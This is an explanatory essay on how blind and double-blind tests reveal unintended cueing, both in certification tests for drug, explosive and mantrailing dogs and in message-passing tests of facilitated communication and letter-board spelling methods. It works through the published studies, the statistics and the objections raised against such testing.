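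If the handler knows that exactly one car contains drugs, he only has to pick the car with the highest score. With the same bell curves, each of the four empty cars will outscore the right car about 1% of the time, so he will pick correctly at least 96% of the time. His chance of success has risen by about 19 percentage points, although the dog is no better than before and nobody has given a cue. These figures are made up, so their resemblance to the real pass rates is not evidence about what happened in the certification tests. But they show that a gap of this size can arise without any help from the evaluator.

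Helfers's story about new teams failing a run of blank searches also fits this explanation. A tester could separate the two causes by adding single-blind trials in which the evaluator knows the answer but the handler does not know the number of targets. If pass rates in these trials fell to the double-blind level, the unknown number would be the main cause. If they stayed near 94% and 100%, the evaluators would be the more likely cause.

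Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on a second attempt. Quigley-McBride and colleagues take this as a sign that practice with double-blind trials may easily fix at least some of the problem, but a second attempt also gives an unlucky team another chance. If every team had a 72% chance of passing any vehicle test, 72% of those that failed would pass the next time without having learned anything, and allowing one retry would raise the overall pass rate to 92%. The second attempts are more useful as evidence against the idea that these dogs had relied entirely on evaluators to find drugs. A dog that had done so should not start finding them just because it gets another blind test.

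The researchers also surveyed 20 handlers, who generally thought well of double-blind trials. The handlers found the trials harder but closer to real work, and said that they improved their training and confidence. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to introduce such tests, but 20 handlers is a small group compared with 133 teams, and those who disliked the tests may have been less willing to answer the survey. Greater confidence also doesn't show that the handlers became more accurate.

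### A demanding standard and a test of trailing dogs

Teams can do badly even when the evaluator knows the answers. Karpinsky and colleagues tested 56 explosive-detection teams at three US sites, using the searches in ANSI/ASB 092 and some more realistic ones. To pass, a team had to alert correctly to at least 90% of the targets and have a false-alert rate below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day passed. The best found 88% of the targets with a 6% false-alert rate, and 46 teams found fewer than 70%.

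The tests were single-blind, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators might have given unintentional clues. Clues to the right place should have improved the scores, so they are a poor explanation for the failures, and double-blind results might have been even worse. Teams that did well on the standard's searches also tended to do well on the realistic ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the standard may predict performance at work. But evaluators knew the answers in both kinds of search, so unintentional clues could account for some of that agreement.

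A lack of practice with the materials explains part of the result. Four of the six required explosives are hard for teams to obtain for training. At the first site, teams found one of the explosives in taped parcels only 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. At the second site, where the boxes had no tape, the figures were 70% and 100%. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* offers preliminary evidence that less than a day of structured training may help teams search sealed parcels, although repeated practice could also explain the improvement. But at the third site, detection of one explosive fell from 92% on the first day to 35% on the second.

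Few handlers had prepared for this test. In the survey for *Insights from the field*, 44% had never heard of the standard, and only 14% said their dog had certified under it. Some teams may therefore have been competent even though every team failed. The failures do show that a certificate from one organisation is weak evidence of how a dog would do in another's test.

Mantrailing dogs instead follow the scent of one particular person after sniffing something that person has worn. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (Volmary, 2026) tested 70 teams at crossroads on two disused military sites. In the simpler test, one person walked off in a direction chosen by lot, and the dog had to start in the same direction. In the harder test, four strangers walked off in four directions, and the handler then drew one of five identical jars, each containing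 a black sock. Four of the socks belonged to the walkers and the fifth to someone who was not there. If the handler drew the fifth, the right response was to follow nobody.

The dogs started in the right direction in 28% of the simpler tests, where guessing would give 25%. In the harder test, they were right 18% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When the sock belonged to the absent person, they correctly refused to follow anyone in only 11% of trials.

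Fourteen of the 70 teams got the harder test right on their first attempt, which is the one in five expected from guessing. Volmary invited them back with six other teams that had shown some sign of interest in the right trail. Three of these 20 teams succeeded in the second round, and none of the five teams in a third round did. The narcotics certification instead retested only the teams that failed, which could add to the number of passes but couldn't show how many of the earlier passes were luck.

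Some dogs followed routes that the organisers had planned but nobody had walked. The coordinator, who went along on the searches, knew the possible routes but not which one had been randomly drawn as the correct one for that dog. Volmary suggests that cueing and expectation led the dogs along these "ghost trails", though a path may also attract a dog for its own sake. Any cues from the coordinator could have led a dog along a planned route, but could not have indicated which route was correct.

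Volmary cautions that these results do not apply to detection dogs in general. A detection dog looks for an odour it has smelled hundreds of times in training, whereas a mantrailing dog must match a new person's scent to one of several trails in the open air. The initial direction is also a strict measure of success, and only about 60% of the dogs had passed a full or partial mantrailing examination. But the test showed that a dog can choose the wrong trail and still follow it convincingly for hundreds of metres, and this kind of fault could occur in any scent work.

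### How many blank trials are enough?

A few blank trials without a false alert are only weak evidence that a team's false-alert rate is low. Suppose a team searches 29 blank rooms, mixed in with others that contain targets, and makes no false alert in any of the blanks. If its true false-alert rate were p per blank search, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^29. That probability is 5% when p is 9.8%, so 9.8% is the 95% upper bound on the false-alert rate. A team with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of this result. With 28 blank rooms the bound would be 10.1%, so 29 is the smallest number of blank searches without a false alert that brings it below 10%.

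| Clean blank trials | 95% upper bound on the false-alert rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A team that makes one false alert would need 46 blank trials, instead of 29, to bring the bound below 10%. The same uncertainty applies to finding targets. A team that finds nine out of ten targets meets the requirement on Washington's scoresheet, but a team that finds only 61% in the long run would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

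These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the team has the same chance of a false alert in each. Those assumptions don't hold if the dog gets tired, if earlier dogs have left scent at the same spot, or if the handler works out that the blanks come in a block and stops calling alerts. Testers can pool blank trials from many teams to get a large sample, but the false-alert rate is then an average for the group and may hide one very poor team.

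### How often is an alert right?

A police officer cannot judge how likely an alert is to be right from the false-alert rate alone, even if that rate is accurate, because the likelihood also depends on how many searches contain a target. Suppose a team detects 90% of targets and makes a false alert in 10% of searches without one, and that 5% of its searches contain a target. In 1,000 searches, the team would alert in 45 of the 50 with a target and 95 of the 950 without one. Only 45 of its 140 alerts, or 32%, would be right.

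The share changes a great deal with the proportion of searches that contain a target:

| Searches with a target | Alerts that are right, at 10% false alerts | Alerts that are right, at 1% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 83% |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 15% |

The bottom row is plausible for bomb dogs. A handler in *Insights from the field* described searching about 500 cars, all of them blank. With so few bombs to find, most alerts will be false even for a very good team. That may be acceptable, because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a car that doesn't contain one. A drug dog's false alerts are harder to justify, because missing drugs is less serious than missing a bomb, and a false alert may still lead to a search of someone who has done nothing wrong.

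By the same arithmetic, finds on the street are poor evidence of a dog's ability. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that about 99% of the searches for which officers fetch a dog end in an alert, and explained that the officers already know what is in the car. If they do, even a dog that alerted at every car would have an excellent record. If half of the cars that officers chose to search contained drugs, such a dog would be right half the time without smelling anything.

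## Testing who writes a facilitated message

In a message-passing test, the disabled person sees something the facilitator cannot, and the pair then spells what it was. If the disabled person is the author, the pair should do about as well as when the facilitator knows the answer. A dog's false alert gives little hint of whose mistake it was, but a spelled word can indicate who wrote it. If the disabled person saw a key, the facilitator saw a cup and the pair typed "cup", the facilitator almost certainly chose the letters.

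### How to run the test

The tester starts with an open condition, in which the facilitator and the person being facilitated see the same pictures and spell the names in their usual way. They should use their own keyboard in a familiar room, and the facilitator should be someone who already gets good results with this person. If the pair can't name pictures that both have seen, the tester can't learn anything about authorship from their later failures.

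The tester then shows each of them a picture that the other cannot see, usually with a screen between them, or plays them different questions through separate headphones. The two pictures are the same on some trials and different on others, in random order. The facilitator should not know which kind of trial it is, because if she knows that the pictures differ, she may hold back or try to guess what the other person saw.

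Guessing is much easier for a facilitator who has seen the whole set of pictures. With five known pictures, she would be right one time in five by chance. *Controlled Studies* summarises an experiment by Cabay (1994) in which the facilitators knew the possible items. Pairs were right 95% of the time when the facilitator knew which item had come up and 19% when she did not. Ten of the 11 right answers given when she did not know were responses to blank cards, so they don't show that anyone had read a question. Using a large set of new pictures avoids most of the problem of guessing.

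Someone who knows neither picture should write down the letters, and a camera should record the hand and the keyboard. A scorer then compares each answer with both pictures without knowing who saw which. The tester has to decide beforehand how to treat near misses, such as "bll" for a ball.

Researchers studying facilitated communication often call a test double-blind when neither the facilitator nor the person being facilitated knows what the other saw. By the stricter definition used for detection dogs, the test is only single-blind if the researcher who showed the pictures stays in the room. This matters only when the pair succeeds, because the researcher may have given the answer away.

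### What each answer means

| The pair spells | If the facilitator saw nothing | If the facilitator saw a different picture |
|---|---|---|
| The person's picture | The person probably supplied it, unless it leaked or the facilitator guessed | The same, but a guess is less likely, because the facilitator had another answer in mind |
| The facilitator's picture | Cannot happen | The facilitator supplied it |
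| Neither | The person may have failed, or the facilitator may have guessed wrongly | This trial does not identify an author |

If the tester only hides the picture from the facilitator, a failure has many possible explanations. The person may have been nervous or tired. Douglas Biklen, who popularised the method in the United States, suggested that some users have trouble finding a particular word on demand. If the two people see different pictures and the pair types the name of the facilitator's, none of this explains the result, because someone too anxious to type "key" should also make mistakes typing "cup".

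A different-picture trial is also a false-information condition if the facilitator believes both people are looking at the same picture. It works like the paper markers that misled dog handlers. A message that names the facilitator's picture contains the facilitator's knowledge and not the person's own, even if the person read the facilitator's mind, as a determined believer could argue. *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, in The Transmitter, reports that one popular podcast claims spellers are telepathic.

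The test can be short if the claim is that the person writes nearly everything. Suppose a pair names 80% of pictures correctly when both people see them. If the person really is the author, the chance that the pair fails to name the person's picture twice in a row is 0.2², or 4%. A smaller contribution takes more trials to detect. If the pair named the person's picture in only 20% of trials, the chance of never naming it in 14 trials would be 0.8^14, or about 4%.

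### The O.D. Heck study

In 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using facilitated communication with autistic people in their care. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues tested 12 of these people with nine facilitators and published the results in 1993. The abstract, in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*, calls the 12 the programme's most competent users. Nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method. The researchers had fully expected to find at least some evidence that the messages were genuine.

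Twelve people typed the names of familiar objects in pictures under three conditions: with a facilitator who could not see the picture, with a facilitator who could encourage them but not touch them, and with a facilitator who saw either the same picture or a different one. Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication scored the answers.

When the facilitator and the typist saw different pictures, the only correct names typed were those of the facilitator's picture. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?* reports that none of a total of 180 trials produced a clearly correct response to the person's own card. This total presumably leaves out the same-picture trials, because Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) report in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* that pairs did name the picture when both had seen it. The typists still produced plenty of answers, and some pairs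 typed spontaneous remarks between tasks.

These results are very strong evidence about those 12 people, but weaker evidence about everyone else. If one user in five wrote their own messages, a random group of 12 would include no such users about 7% of the time. However, Wheeler's group consisted of the people for whom the method seemed to work best, so it was not random.

Eberlin and colleagues tested another 21 people in the same year, after 20 hours of training in the method. The facilitators could not see the pictures, and white noise in their headphones kept them from hearing the questions. No one showed unexpected literacy, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training sessions. Viadero (1993) reported in *Facilitated Communication Under New Scrutiny* that ten of the facilitators already knew the students, and that some questions were about the students'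 feelings instead of the names of things.

Together, the two studies found no successes among 33 people. If the method worked for one user in five, the chance of this result would be less than one in a thousand. If it worked for only one in 20, the chance would be about 18%. Two studies of this size are therefore enough to reject the claim that the method generally works, but not to rule out that it works for a few people.

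### Tests for the courts

A court needs to know who is writing the messages of one particular facilitator and communicator, and it can have that pair tested. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist at Boston Children's Hospital, tested pairs in abuse cases. In 1992, Janyce Boynton facilitated messages in which Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old girl in Maine, accused her parents of sexual abuse. Shane tested the two, and the results clearly showed that Boynton was controlling the words, according to The Daily Orange's *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* (2016). Boynton was shocked and soon gave up the method.

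Shane and Kearns published a test of one facilitator and one disabled person in 1994. They used recordings to give the two either the same information or different information. *Controlled Studies* reports that every answer was right when the information was the same and wrong when it was different.

Other researchers got similar results. Hudson, Melita and Arnold (1993) tested a person whose facilitated messages had accused family members of abuse, and whether the responses were correct depended on what the facilitator heard through headphones. Calculator and Hatch (1995) tested a boy whose father had spent six months away from home because of such messages. The answers were all correct when the facilitators knew them, but the boy could not produce them otherwise. Siegel (1995) brought in new facilitators for two children and got essentially random answers. This result is weaker evidence,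 because the children had no established partnership with them.

A failed test means the court should give no weight to the typed accusation as the child's testimony, but it does not prove that the abuse didn't happen. Viadero reported in 1993 that at least 22 cases had become public since 1990 and six had ended in convictions or guilty pleas.

### Every user in two Finnish schools

Because the method might work for only a few people, Saloviita and colleagues set out to test every child who used it, rather than selected cases, at the only two schools in a Finnish city known to use it regularly. The 11 children were 7 to 15 years old and had used it for one to three years. Based on what the children typed, school staff thought six of them had normal or superior intelligence.

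The researchers made the sessions as ordinary as they could. The school speech therapist ran them, mostly in her usual room. The children used their paper keyboards and worked with the facilitators whom the schools considered most successful. The therapist held the picture out of the facilitator's view or asked the facilitator to close her eyes, rather than using a screen.

| Task | What the facilitator saw | Right answers |
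|---|---|---|
| Name an object | The same object | 63 of 72 |
| Name an object | Nothing | 1 of 41 |
| Name a picture | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describe a picture | A word loosely connected with it | 0 of 35 |
| Copy written words | The same words | 18 of 28 |
| Copy written words | Different words | 2 of 72 |
| Write one's own name | Nothing, not even the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

The pairs were right in 81 of the 100 trials in which the facilitator saw the answer. At that rate, they would have been right in about 147 of the 182 trials in which the facilitator didn't know the answer, but they were right in only three. One of the three correct answers was for a pocket knife, which had already come up twice, and the pair had just typed the same word for a ball. The other two answers were only partly right. One was "boy boy drives" for "a boy eats".

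The trials in which the facilitator and child had different written words show most clearly where the answers came from. The facilitator's word came up in 35 of 72 answers (49%), and the child's in two. Most of the rest were nonsense. When both had the same word, it came up in 64% of 28 trials. The extra 15 points could be a small contribution from the children, but with so few same-word trials, the gap could easily be due to chance.

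The description task allowed for trouble finding words, because any reasonable description of the event counted as correct. One picture showed a sleeping rabbit, and the facilitator had seen only the word "sleeps". No pair mentioned a rabbit, but several typed that a girl was sleeping, and one of these added that she was in bed and that it was night.

In the last task, the facilitators knew the answer but had their eyes closed, and no child's name was spelled. The therapist then quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over. The rest kept tapping on the blank cardboard, so in their case the facilitator was evidently the one who needed to see the letters.

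The study had weaknesses. A facilitator could have opened her eyes, and the therapist, who knew the answers, sat across the table. Peeking or cues from the therapist would have produced more right answers, so they cannot explain the failures. The researchers also knew which condition each answer came from when they scored it, but an outsider who did not know this rescored about a quarter of the answers and agreed 99% of the time. One girl gave no facilitated answers because she preferred to speak, so the study has facilitated results for only ten children, although summaries usually count 11.

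### What the reviews found

Schlosser and colleagues wrote the review *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) for an international society for people who use or work on communication aids. They used only experimental data to judge who wrote the messages. They found unequivocal evidence that the facilitators did, and concluded that the method had no validity.

Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues updated this in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, which found 18 papers, 15 of them commentaries. The other three used typed interviews without first checking who was typing. The review established that nobody had published a new test, although people sometimes cite it as further evidence against the method.

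Some of the reviewers, including Shane, have long criticized facilitated communication, which is a reason to check their conclusions against the studies themselves. Saloviita and colleagues reviewed the papers published since 1999. The studies that used controlled message-passing trials all went against the method, while those without such controls all supported it. The method failed one group's controlled trials, but the group still argued from its clinical experience that it worked.

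### Successes after practice

Bernard Rimland, who directed the Autism Research Institute, told Viadero that 38 studies had tested 304 people by late 1993, and that 11 of them had shown signs of communicating. This is just under 4%, low enough that a few lucky guesses or leaks could affect it.

The best-known controlled study in favour of facilitated communication is *Investigation of Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (1996). Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham reported that some users could pass information to facilitators who did not have it, and did better after a lot of practice with the test. If so, earlier researchers may have missed real abilities because they stopped testing too soon. *Controlled Studies*, a list on a critics' website, omits this experiment, which makes the website's claim that no reliably controlled study supports the method less convincing.

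But results may improve with practice because the typist gets used to the test, or because the facilitator learns which words tend to come up and how to recognise one from its first few letters. A tester could tell these explanations apart by using new words in every session and giving the facilitator false ones. If the typist had improved, the messages should still contain the correct words.

Other researchers also tested people repeatedly, without success. Vazquez (1995) ran the test as a game with three people over five months, and none of them typed a right answer without the facilitator's help. One who saw a banana typed "little green garbage truck". This shows that long practice does not always help, but three people are too few to refute Cardinal and colleagues.

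It is also worth retesting the people who succeed, as Volmary did with the mantrailing dogs. Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994) had seven students take part in school activities, then told their facilitators either the truth or something false about what the students had done. Every facilitator guided the typing to a large degree, but two students seemed to pass on some information that their facilitator did not have. When the researchers later retested one of these two, the student passed on nothing through facilitation but got everything right with a picture-card exchange system.

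### People who type without touch

Defenders also point to people who began with facilitation and now type without anyone touching them. *Perspective*, an article defending the method, explains that facilitators were originally meant to reduce their support as the person improved. Syracuse University's centre for the method told Viadero that a small number of students had reached the point of typing without being touched.

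Someone who types unaided about things that nobody else present knows is the author of those messages, however they learned to type. But a helper can cue a typist without touching them, as questioners did with the horse Clever Hans. If a helper sits nearby and watches the keys, the tester should show the typist something while the helper is away, and keep the helper out of sight during the answer. Success would show that the typist writes their own messages now, but not who wrote the earlier ones, when someone was holding their hand.

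Independent typing also doesn't show that facilitation taught the skill. Two of the Finnish children could read and write short words on their own. One had learned the basics before she used facilitation. The other showed these skills after about a year of it, but he was also at school that year, and Saloviita and colleagues could not say what part facilitation had played.

Replacing the facilitator's hand with a device also tests the claim that users mainly need physical support. Edelson, Rimland and colleagues (1998) did this with six autistic people, according to *Controlled Studies*. All six did better than chance with a human facilitator, and none could type with the mechanical support. A device can't adjust to a person as a hand can, but using one prevents the facilitator from guiding the answers by hand.

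### The dispute over eye-tracking

In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), University of Virginia psychologist Vikram Jaswal and his colleagues used eye movements to study who was choosing the letters. Nine nonspeaking autistic people wore head-mounted eye-trackers while they spelled answers on a letter board held by an assistant. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, made few spelling mistakes, and usually looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it. Jaswal and his colleagues concluded that the participants were probably choosing the letters themselves.

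This is much better evidence than an impressive essay. None of the Finnish children kept their eyes steadily on the keyboard, and an eye-tracker would have shown that they were not choosing keys by sight. The speed is also hard to explain if the speller has to wait for an obvious signal before each letter.

People look at a letter before pointing to it whether they thought of it themselves or picked up a cue, so their gaze doesn't show who chose the letter. A speller who follows small movements of the board doesn't need to look at the assistant. Kezuka's subject J, whose mother had supported her typing for years, responded almost at once to tiny changes in force, so people with practice can follow cues quickly.

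Katharine Beals, a researcher at Drexel University and a critic of these methods, replied to Jaswal in 2021 in *A Recent Eye-Tracking Study Fails to Reveal Agency in Assisted Autistic Communication*. More eye-tracking alone would not answer the objection about cues, because it records where spellers look but not whose knowledge they are using. Asking questions the assistant could not hear while tracking the speller's eyes would resolve much of the dispute. If the spelling stayed as fast and accurate as before, cueing by the assistant would be a very poor explanation.

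Two other kinds of measurement face the same difficulty. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) used accelerometers, which record movement, in a single case. Accelerometers can help show who moved, but J moved her own finger to the keys and still depended on her mother's knowledge. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's writing styles in facilitated texts. This is a reasonable argument against the view that the user contributes nothing. But the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show with certainty who supplied the content of a message, which a court or a doctor needs to know.

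### Testing with a letter board in the air

The test needs some changes for the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, because the facilitator usually holds the board and may prompt the speller with words and gestures. A screen between them would get in the way. It is easier to send the facilitator out while the speller looks at the picture. Whoever showed the picture should then leave before the facilitator comes back.

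If the board can move, the film has to show both the fingertip and the board. Whoever transcribes the film should not hear the facilitator call out the letters. A tablet that records each touch would remove the need to judge where the finger landed, but the facilitator could still move the tablet.

The pair should use its usual hand-held board in the main test, so that an unfamiliar stand cannot explain a failure. Further trials with the board on a stand, or with the facilitator out of sight, can then help find the source of any cue.

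Thinking Person's Guide to Autism objects that sceptics contradict themselves by saying both that facilitators cue spellers to point to the right letters and that spellers aren't pointing to the letters facilitators call out. The two claims can't both explain the same letter, but a facilitator may steer the finger on one letter and misread where it points on the next, just as a dog handler may cue one alert and imagine another. The film and the independent transcript would show how often the letters were misread.

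Hardly anyone has run such a test. *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder* (Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues, 2019) found no study that met its criteria. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, July 2026) covered more of the newer methods and also found none. The Transmitter reports that the 2026 search produced 5,856 publications. It should have found any suitable test published in 2025, but may have been too early to include one from the middle of 2026.

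In 2018, a journal was about to publish one exception, a message-passing study of a mother and her minimally verbal son, but the mother withdrew her consent because she believed readers could identify her. According to the abstract, which is still online, the researchers compared blinded and unblinded trials and found no evidence of authentic communication. The study is unpublished and tested only one pair, so it provides very little evidence about other spellers.

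Jaswal told The Transmitter that the 2026 review's criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye-tracking studies and analyses of movement and style. Those studies belong in a wider review of how people spell on letter boards, but they don't replace a test in which the facilitator doesn't know the answer. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks that some autistic people may benefit from facilitated communication, and that message passing is a very reasonable way to look for them if enough people take part.

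The suspicion that facilitators write the messages spelled on letter boards comes mainly from the older method's results and from what the two methods have in common, since the helper still watches the letters and controls the board. The lack of studies is not itself evidence for it.

### What a failed test leaves open

A person who fails a message-passing test may still be able to communicate without a facilitator. The student whom Simon and colleagues retested got every answer right with picture cards, but none through facilitation. One of the Finnish girls saw a picture of a teddy bear eating honey. She typed nonsense with a facilitator, but on her own she wrote that the teddy was eating honey, leaving out only a space between two words.

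Most of the other Finnish children could do less, but eight of the ten who tried could point without any support to pictures of all ten everyday objects when the therapist named them. One boy failed every time until the researcher first pointed to each picture herself. He could then do it too, so his first score would have understated what he knew.

Only two of the ten could point to the right letters, so the other eight probably could not have written the sentences attributed to them. But people do not need to spell to communicate. Roberts, Hardesty and Zane cite substantial evidence that picture exchange, manual signs and speech-generating devices can improve understanding and expression. A child who cannot yet read could start by using a picture to ask for a drink.

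## Why blind tests were resisted and which objections hold

Many facilitators in the early 1990s agreed to blind tests because they wanted to settle doubts about their own influence. *Putting FC/S2C/RPM to the Test*, an article by a former facilitator who has taken a double-blind test, suggests that worries about the stress of testing arose after many tests had disappointed the facilitators. Promoters of the newer letter-board methods have avoided blind tests from the start. PhillyVoice (2026) reports that Soma Mukhopadhyay, who devised the Rapid Prompting Method, and Elizabeth Vosseller, who launched Spelling to Communicate, have declined to submit their methods to such tests.

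An objection that someone raises only after a bad result looks like an excuse, but it may still be correct.

### A rule for sorting the objections

Most of the objections say that something other than cueing could cause failure in a blind test, such as nerves, an unusual task or trouble finding a word. These difficulties would affect a speller whether or not the facilitator had seen the picture, so they can explain failures in the blind trials only if the pair also fails open trials of the same task in the same session.

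Suppose a pair correctly names 80% of pictures when both people can see them, and the stress of blind trials halves that score. The pair should still name 40% in the blind trials, and the chance of naming none in ten trials would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Stress could explain a score of zero only if it caused failure on every blind trial but not on the open ones, even when the tester mixes the two in random order.

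The rule can also support an objection. If the pair also does badly in the open trials, the cause may be the room, the task or the speller's mood.

But the rule cannot settle an objection about something that happens only when the helper doesn't know the answer. For example, a facilitator who has not seen the picture may lose confidence, and the speller may sense this and give up. That would produce success in open trials and failure in blind ones, just as cueing would. A false-information condition can separate the two explanations, because the facilitator then thinks she knows the answer and has no reason to lose confidence.

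### Anxiety and trust

Advocates for spellers argue that message-passing tests are unethical and cause anxiety that makes spellers more likely to fail, according to The Transmitter. Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old autistic woman who types on a keyboard held by her mother, considers calls for such tests disrespectful to disabled people. PhillyVoice asked why she could not communicate alone after 23 years of spelling. The typed reply was, "I can do it in certain environments that don't include interviews with strangers."

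Anxiety is a poor explanation for the results of the controlled tests, though it could plausibly cause a bad interview. The Finnish pairs usually succeeded when the facilitator had seen the answer and almost never when she had not. The same speech therapist ran both kinds of trial. *Putting FC/S2C/RPM to the Test* reports that the researchers generally chose the most successful pairs, worked in familiar places and let the disabled person stop at any time. The article also reports finding no controlled study in which stress had affected the results.

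The article also argues that people who have supposedly earned degrees and started businesses through facilitation can surely manage a few simple questions. This is a fair reply to someone who believes the spellers did those things themselves. But it is weak evidence about how anxious the spellers are, because if the facilitators wrote the coursework, a degree is no evidence that the speller can cope with an exam.

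Bonker's mother, Virginia Breen, says that severely autistic people need coaches to help control their anxiety. If so, it would be unfair to take the coach away and treat the resulting silence as proof of cueing. PhillyVoice describes a 17-year-old, Noah Simmons, who often got lost when his mother stopped prompting him or holding the board. He may have been missing her cues, her encouragement or both. A blind test avoids this problem because the mother can stay, hold the board and encourage him as usual, without knowing the answer. Someone the speller trusts can show the picture, so the test does not need a stranger.

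Even if anxiety does not explain the failures, testing can distress the person, and testers should take that seriously. Consent is also difficult to establish. If a letter board spells out a refusal to be tested, the words may be the facilitator's, so accepting them as the speller's would assume what the test is meant to find out. But ignoring them could override the speller's own refusal. The person's guardian and an ethics board can approve the test, and the tester can stop if the person pushes the letter board away or leaves, since those actions do not depend on a facilitator.

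### The duty to presume competence

Many defenders of facilitated communication, including Douglas Biklen, hold that people should presume a disabled person is competent. There is a good moral argument for this. If teachers wrongly assume that a child cannot understand, the child may lose years of education, whereas offering interesting lessons to a child who cannot follow them may do less harm. Nobody asks speaking people to prove that their words are their own before listening to them, so on this view a blind test puts an unfair burden on people who have already had to fight to be heard.

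However, a message-passing test assumes that the speller can recognise an object such as a key and, as the facilitator claims, spell its name, so it does not presume incompetence. It checks for the facilitator's influence, which a speaking person's words do not depend on in the same way. Hemsley, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding the communication rights of minimally- or non-speaking people*, treat finding out who is writing as a way to protect the right to communicate. They recommend responding to the results by providing effective communication aids. The duty to respect disabled people supports that recommendation, because a failed test should lead to more help, but it does not justify attributing to someone a message they may not have written.

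Biklen's objection that some users cannot find a word on demand also fails under the sorting rule, because naming a key requires the same word whether or not the facilitator can see the key. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham's objection about practice is stronger, and testers can meet it by allowing practice in both open and blind conditions.

### Why not rely on what people have seen?

Supporters also argue that anyone who watches the method can see that it works. In The MAHA Report's *Autism Coordinating Committee Charts a Hopeful Future*, a writer who supports US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s movement dismisses the negative studies and says, "I have seen and heard how well the method in fact does work." He asks whether a helper's involvement means the person isn't communicating.

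It doesn't, and a blind test allows the involvement. But he was watching under unblinded conditions, and von Osten saw equally convincing demonstrations from his horse for years.

Vikram Jaswal, the psychologist who tracked spellers' eyes, wants more research, but he and his co-authors wrote in a January 2026 commentary, quoted in The Transmitter, that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind." They also thought that a randomised controlled trial would be inappropriate at this stage. They may be right about the trial, which would compare people taught the method with people who were not. If facilitators helped the taught group to answer the final test, the facilitators' knowledge would be counted as the spellers' progress, which is a reason to run message-passing tests first.

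### Objections from dog handlers

Dog trainers and handlers denounced Lisa Lit's study, in which paper markers misled handlers about where a scent was. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that handlers felt they had been "kind of tricked into this and taken advantage of". This is a reasonable complaint about how the researchers treated them, but it doesn't explain why the alerts clustered at the markers, since the handlers did not yet know they had been tricked.

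The complaint also doesn't apply to most blind tests, because they don't require lying to handlers. The tester can tell handlers in advance that some or all of the cars may be empty. A certifying body only needs to know whether the team can do the job, so it has no reason to mislead the handler.

Some handlers do not believe that unwitting cueing happens. Kaste's *Weighing Doubts About How Drug-Sniffing Dogs Are Used* describes one officer, waiting to take a certification test, who thought it was impossible. Faraday's table-turners were just as sure that they were pressing straight down.

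The best objection from dog work is that nobody can reward or correct the dog at the right moment if the trainer doesn't know where the odour is. In *The Double Blind Training Trap* (2026), Weiman, a retired sheriff's office trainer, argues that such a trainer cannot tell whether the dog was right, the dog missed something, or the handler made a mistake.

This objection is sound. Opening a sealed answer sheet afterwards would tell the handler what went wrong, but too late to teach the dog. Weiman is right to accept double-blind testing and object only to calling it training. A test measures what the dog has already learned, so it doesn't need an immediate reward.

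Training can still include searches that are blind for the handler, while a trainer who is out of sight signals when to give the reward. Occasional double-blind searches would show whether the team had come to rely on the trainer. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* disagreed about when feedback should be given in tests, but many valued discovering their weaknesses in a test before encountering them at work.

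### Are certificates and field records enough?

Handlers sometimes argue that a certificate and a record of successful searches already show that a dog is reliable. But a certificate's value as evidence depends on the test used to award it, and most tests of detection dogs are single-blind.

A different problem with field records is that nobody knows the right answer even after the search. Gunnar Fulmer, the police dog handler from Walla Walla, told NPR that an empty car "doesn't mean the dog can't smell it", because the odour gets into clothing and the lining of the roof. He is right that a dog can smell drugs in a car where a search finds none. But the same explanation can be given for every false alert, so field records cannot show which alerts old odours caused and which the handler caused. In a certification test, the organisers can use vehicles that have never held drugs, so old odours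 cannot explain an alert.

Fulmer also said that officers use dogs mainly to confirm what they already suspect. A dog's alert can confirm a suspicion only if the alert does not depend on that suspicion. Suppose officers' suspicions are right 30% of the time, and a dog alerts at 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without them. If the dog works independently of its handler, an alert raises the chance of finding drugs from 30% to 79%. If it alerts whenever its handler is suspicious, the chance stays at 30%, although the officer now appears to have two reasons for the search.

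### What people stand to lose

Some resistance has little to do with these arguments. Nancy D'Erasmo, whose son was 16 when he started the Rapid Prompting Method, recalls in WSJ Free Expression's *Is the Rapid Prompting Method a Miracle or Mirage?* that she and her husband sobbed at his first session. "I don't care what anybody thinks," she said. A parent in her position has, or seems to have, regained a child who can talk to her. Noah Simmons's typed messages describe friends and conversation, and one passage ends with "Im human now". His mother acknowledges that whoever holds the board could be steering his words, but she could lose all of this if a test confirmed it.

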